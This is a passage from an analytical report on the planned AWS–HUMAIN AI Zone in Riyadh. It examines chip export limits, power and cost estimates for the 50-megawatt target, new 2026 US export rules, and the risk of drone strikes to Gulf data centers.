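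Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered exports of tens of thousands of chips over two or three years manageable. They were concerned if Saudi or Emirati companies could acquire computing power equal to more than about 400,000 of Nvidia's older H100s within two years. They counted a GB200 as about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, HUMAIN's 35,000 GB300s would equal about 87,500 H100s, well within the safer range. If all 150,000 accelerators were GB300s, they would equal 375,000 H100s, close to the 400,000 threshold. The total could be higher because a GB300 is faster than a GB200, or lower if a large share of the accelerators were Trainium chips.

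AWS's involvement helps with only part of this. If AWS owns the accelerators, the Saudi state cannot simply direct them to its own projects, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought seizing and combining existing data centers would be difficult. American customers could also rent capacity in Riyadh. But the site would still depend on Saudi electricity and be subject to Saudi law, and installing Trainium chips there would leave AWS fewer to install in Virginia.

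### Would a refusal send HUMAIN to China?

According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Sacks argued that the sales would "cement American technology as the global standard" before competitors caught up. Analysts at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also saw the deals as a way to keep AI infrastructure in the Gulf, where China had made inroads, on American technology. They warned that without effective oversight the projects could be American only in a technical sense.

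But Warner and the other members said in May 2025 that China made fewer chips than the Gulf deals promised, and that its chips were worse. ChinaTalk added that every chip China sent to the Gulf would be one less for its own developers, who were already short of them. Lawfare argued that because only the United States could supply advanced chips in large numbers, it could demand more in return, including limits on Saudi investment in Chinese AI.

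The case against a refusal is weaker still for the AI Zone, because AWS would not replace Trainium and Nvidia chips with Huawei's. A refusal would more likely shrink or cancel the site than hand it to China. HUMAIN could look for a Chinese partner elsewhere, although Amin had publicly ruled out Huawei, the most obvious supplier. But he made that promise to get American chips, and he might not have kept it if Washington had turned him down.

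## 2026: a 50-megawatt target, new export rules and physical security

In May 2026, AWS and HUMAIN extended their partnership to HUMAIN ONE, software for companies that want to build AI agents and keep control of them. It includes tools for writing and testing agents, monitoring them for security problems and managing the data they use. HUMAIN (2026) calls it an operating system, though it is closer to a toolkit. HUMAIN planned to sell it worldwide through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for business software.

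HUMAIN ONE can run without the AI Zone, in any of the 39 cloud regions AWS had at the time, and HUMAIN expected it to benefit from the coming Saudi Region. The company repeated the plan to invest more than $5 billion but reported no progress on the AI Zone.

### The August target

On August 31, at the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh, AWS announced the AI Zone's first power figure and first target date. Amazon said AWS and HUMAIN would make "up to 50 megawatts (MW) of capacity available" in the zone by 2028. The hardware would include Trainium chips and "the latest NVIDIA AI infrastructure". In November 2025, the companies had named Nvidia's GB300, which will no longer be the chipmaker's newest product in 2028.

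The target is "up to" 50 megawatts, so a much smaller site would also meet it. "By 2028" could mean by the start of that year or during it. Developing Telecoms' *AWS expands Humain AI Zone plans, Saudi Arabia cloud region on track* (2026) interpreted the target as a 2028 launch with 50 megawatts, but AWS did not rule out opening part of the AI Zone earlier.

AWS also said that its Saudi cloud region was on track to open in December 2026. The region was not yet open on November 28, but was still planned for December, when the software company ifynx checked the status of the kingdom's cloud regions for *Is Azure Available in Saudi Arabia?* (2026). Google and Oracle already had Saudi regions, and Microsoft's website still listed its own, promised for November, as coming soon.

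The AI Zone is a separate project from the Region, so the Region's opening will reveal little about it. In August, AWS described the AI Zone's capacity in the future tense, and there is no public sign that any of its hardware is running.

HUMAIN has accelerators running elsewhere in Saudi Arabia. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that HUMAIN's joint venture with AMD and Cisco was serving customers by September. HUMAIN also runs a cloud service on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, the generation that includes the GB300. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses the service, and HUMAIN plans to expand it to about 35 megawatts by mid-2027, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*. Neither project has a known connection to the AI Zone.

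### Other projects of the same size

In October 2026, HUMAIN announced a plan with Nvidia for up to 84 megawatts, of which 50 would go to an unnamed American customer. AWS is American and has its own 50-megawatt target, but that is not enough to conclude that it is the customer.

The details make that doubtful. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), which draws on reporting by The National, HUMAIN would first install 14 megawatts of Blackwell Ultra systems, about 6,000 GPUs. A further 70 megawatts, about 21,000 GPUs, would use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. The American customer's 50 megawatts would all come from the Vera Rubin part, with a target of June 2027. If these were the same 50 megawatts that AWS promised, there would be no room in them for Trainium.

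AWS could still be the customer for another project, or the two companies could have changed the mix of chips. But HUMAIN has other possible American customers, including xAI, and the Vera Rubin projects were subject to final agreements.

Fifty megawatts is also a common size for HUMAIN's projects. EnterpriseAM reported in 2025 that the company's first data center would have 50 megawatts and 18,000 Nvidia chips. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes a preliminary agreement for the cloud company Nebius to take up to 50 megawatts on the Red Sea coast, far from Riyadh.

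HUMAIN's October tender for a 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh, expandable to 200 megawatts, is a more likely clue to the AI Zone's building. The data center would be in the right city and have enough power, but MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) mentions no link to AWS.

### How many accelerators 50 megawatts can run

The 50-megawatt target looks far too small for the 150,000 accelerators that AWS and HUMAIN announced in November 2025. It works out to 333 watts per accelerator, which would have to cover the chip and its share of the ordinary processors and networking, as well as cooling if the 50 megawatts is the site's total supply.

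An Nvidia GB300 cabinet draws roughly 135 kilowatts, or about 1.9 kilowatts for each of its 72 GPUs. At that rate, 150,000 GPUs would need about 285 megawatts before cooling, several times the 50-megawatt target. Fifty megawatts would run about 26,000 GPUs if all of it went to computing equipment, or about 21,000 if cooling and other losses took a fifth.

The figures for HUMAIN's own projects are similar or lower. They are probably a better guide to what the company means by a megawatt, although its announcements do not specify how much of the power is for cooling.

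Trainium is harder to estimate because its power use is less well documented. Outside estimates put Trainium2 at about 500 watts for the chip alone, and newer accelerators generally use more. The Trainium rows below therefore use 0.7 and 1 kilowatt per chip, including its share of the power used by other equipment. These figures are illustrative, not AWS specifications.

| Basis for the estimate | Kilowatts per accelerator | Accelerators in 50 MW | Power for 150,000 accelerators |
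|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium, lower assumption | 0.7 | about 71,000 | 105 MW |
| Trainium, higher assumption | 1.0 | 50,000 | 150 MW |
| GB300 cabinet, before cooling | 1.9 | about 26,000 | 285 MW |
| HUMAIN's 14 MW Blackwell Ultra plan | 2.3 | about 21,000 | 350 MW |
| HUMAIN's first 50 MW data center | 2.8 | 18,000 | 417 MW |
| HUMAIN's 70 MW Vera Rubin plan | 3.3 | 15,000 | 500 MW |

The larger plan would need two or three times the announced power even if every chip were a Trainium, and about six to ten times if every chip were from Nvidia. The companies have not published the mix of chips.

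Fifty megawatts could not power 150,000 accelerators, the November figure, with any plausible choice of chips. Fewer chips would not necessarily mean less computing, though. Newer chips do more work per watt, so 15,000 Vera Rubin GPUs could outperform a larger number of GB300s.

### What $5 billion would buy

The money also fits poorly with 50 megawatts, which could run 18,000 to 26,000 current Nvidia GPUs. At about $29,000 per chip, the price implied by press coverage of HUMAIN's export approval, those GPUs would cost between $0.5 billion and $0.75 billion.

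In November 2026, HUMAIN signed a loan agreement with the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund. The fund will lend it up to $293 million for GPUs that use about 25 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Doubling that gives about $587 million for 50 megawatts. This is only a rough check on the cost, because $293 million is the loan's limit and HUMAIN may be paying part of the price from other funds.

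MEED estimates the construction contract for HUMAIN's 100-megawatt Riyadh site at $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. At that rate, building a 50-megawatt AI Zone and filling it with current Nvidia chips would cost about $1 billion to $1.25 billion. Servers and networking would add to this, but even if they doubled the hardware cost, the total would be about $2 billion, well short of $5 billion.

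The larger plan has the opposite problem if Nvidia supplies all the chips. At $29,000 each, 150,000 GPUs would cost $4.3 billion. A building with 285 to 417 megawatts of capacity would cost another $2.9 billion to $4.2 billion, so the total would be at least $7 billion before servers and networking.

A site filled mostly with Trainium chips could fit the budget. At 1 kilowatt per chip, 150,000 chips would need a 150-megawatt building costing about $1.5 billion. That would leave $3.5 billion, or roughly $23,000 per chip, for the chips and the equipment around them. This seems feasible because AWS designs Trainium itself and pays no Nvidia markup, though it does not disclose what the chips cost to make.

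These calculations are rough. The $5 billion also covers training and unspecified AWS services, and it could include years of operating costs. Prices will also change before 2028. But the differences are large enough to suggest that the $5 billion was meant for much more than 50 megawatts of hardware.

### A first phase or a smaller plan

The simplest explanation is that 50 megawatts is a first phase. AWS set it as a target for 2028, whereas the 150,000 accelerators never had a date. In Amazon's November 2025 release, Tareq Amin had called the AI Zone only a beginning. In September 2026, Al-Eqtisadiah still reported that the AI Zone would reach 50 megawatts by 2028 "with" up to 150,000 accelerators, and did not mention that the two figures are hard to reconcile.

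AWS and HUMAIN may instead have reduced the plan without announcing it. In August, AWS did not repeat the 150,000 figure, call the 50 megawatts a first phase or mention any later expansion. It gave an investment figure for the Region but none for the AI Zone. Companies announcing the first part of a larger project usually say so, because the larger number attracts more attention.

AWS and HUMAIN have not explained how the two figures fit together. The budget and the older statements make it somewhat more likely that the 50 megawatts are a first phase. This may make little practical difference, since the companies have announced no date, power supply or budget for anything larger.

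The National Infrastructure Fund will lend HUMAIN up to $373 million for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt of computing, according to Nexithon Technologies. That would be enough for the larger version of the AI Zone, but HUMAIN has several other projects that need power.

### New export rules

A 50-megawatt site is much easier to license than one with 150,000 GB300s. The 18,000 to 26,000 current Nvidia GPUs it could hold would fit within HUMAIN's approval for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. Fifty thousand Trainium3 chips would also fit within that approval, since they equal about 17,000 GB300s by total processing performance (TPP).

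HUMAIN's other projects may use up that allowance first. Its October plan alone includes about 6,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 21,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. Counting each Blackwell Ultra GPU as one GB300 would leave about 29,000. The Vera Rubin GPUs would use up the rest if officials counted each as at least 1.4 GB300s. HUMAIN would then need another approval for any Nvidia chips it bought for the AI Zone, unless AWS obtained its own license.

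BIS changed its rules three times in 2026 in ways that affect the Gulf. On May 31, it issued guidance on Chinese-owned buyers outside China. AWS and HUMAIN are not Chinese-owned, so the guidance should not affect their own purchases. It would affect a Chinese company's subsidiary that wanted to install its own accelerators in Riyadh instead of renting AWS's.

HUMAIN's ownership could still attract attention. Nexithon Technologies reports that Aramco, whose venture capital arm invested in the Chinese AI company Zhipu, holds 49% of HUMAIN. If the report is right, critics of the chip sales can point to a HUMAIN shareholder's tie to China, whereas before they could point only to ties elsewhere in the Saudi state.

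In July, BIS eased its export rules for the UAE, but Saudi Arabia remains subject to the license requirement that BIS restored in November for country group D:4. An Emirati data center may therefore get chips sooner than one in Riyadh, which is a disadvantage for a site that hopes to attract customers worldwide.

The third change may matter most to how AWS and HUMAIN run the AI Zone. On November 16, BIS issued an interim final rule on overseas data centers. An agency can put this type of rule into force before considering public comments. BIS named five additional countries in the rule, but not Saudi Arabia.

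The same rule includes checks on data-center customers, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says it targets remote access to GPUs. Earlier controls dealt mainly with who received a chip, so the checks shift the government's attention to who uses it. The effect on the AI Zone will depend on the terms of its licenses and on what AWS and HUMAIN sell there. A little-known foreign company that wants thousands of accelerators for several months would need much closer checks than a Saudi ministry that sends questions to Allam.

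The rule makes it more urgent for AWS and HUMAIN to decide which of them checks the customers HUMAIN signs. Strict checks would also slow sign-ups, and HUMAIN relies on customers to raise money for its data centers.

### Drone strikes on AWS data centers

On March 1, 2026, during Iran's retaliation for American and Israeli attacks, drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE. Another strike landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from fighting the fires. It advised customers to back up their data and consider moving their work to other parts of the world.

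The strikes in the UAE disrupted two of the cloud region's three Availability Zones at once, so the separation between zones that usually protects a region was not enough. Even customers who had spread their programs across several zones, as AWS recommends, could lose service.

The Saudi Region will also have three zones, so it could fail in the same way. The AI Zone would be vulnerable for a different reason, because accelerators used for training sit close together and one strike on the building or its power supply could stop a whole job. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can store them abroad, so they could avoid losing all their work. But to continue, they would have to find thousands of free accelerators elsewhere. AWS and HUMAIN might also need new export licenses to replace any destroyed chips.

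Riyadh is several hundred kilometers inland, which gives air defenses more warning than they have on the Gulf coast, but the city is still within range. Iran-backed Houthi forces in Yemen fired missiles and drones at it several times between 2017 and 2022.

AWS did not mention the strikes in its August announcement or describe any special protection for its Saudi sites. HUMAIN's May release, two months after the strikes, promised that the Saudi Region would meet "the highest levels of availability, security, compliance and data protection", a general description of AWS regions. The companies set the 2028 target after the strikes, so they presumably still consider Riyadh safe enough for the AI Zone.
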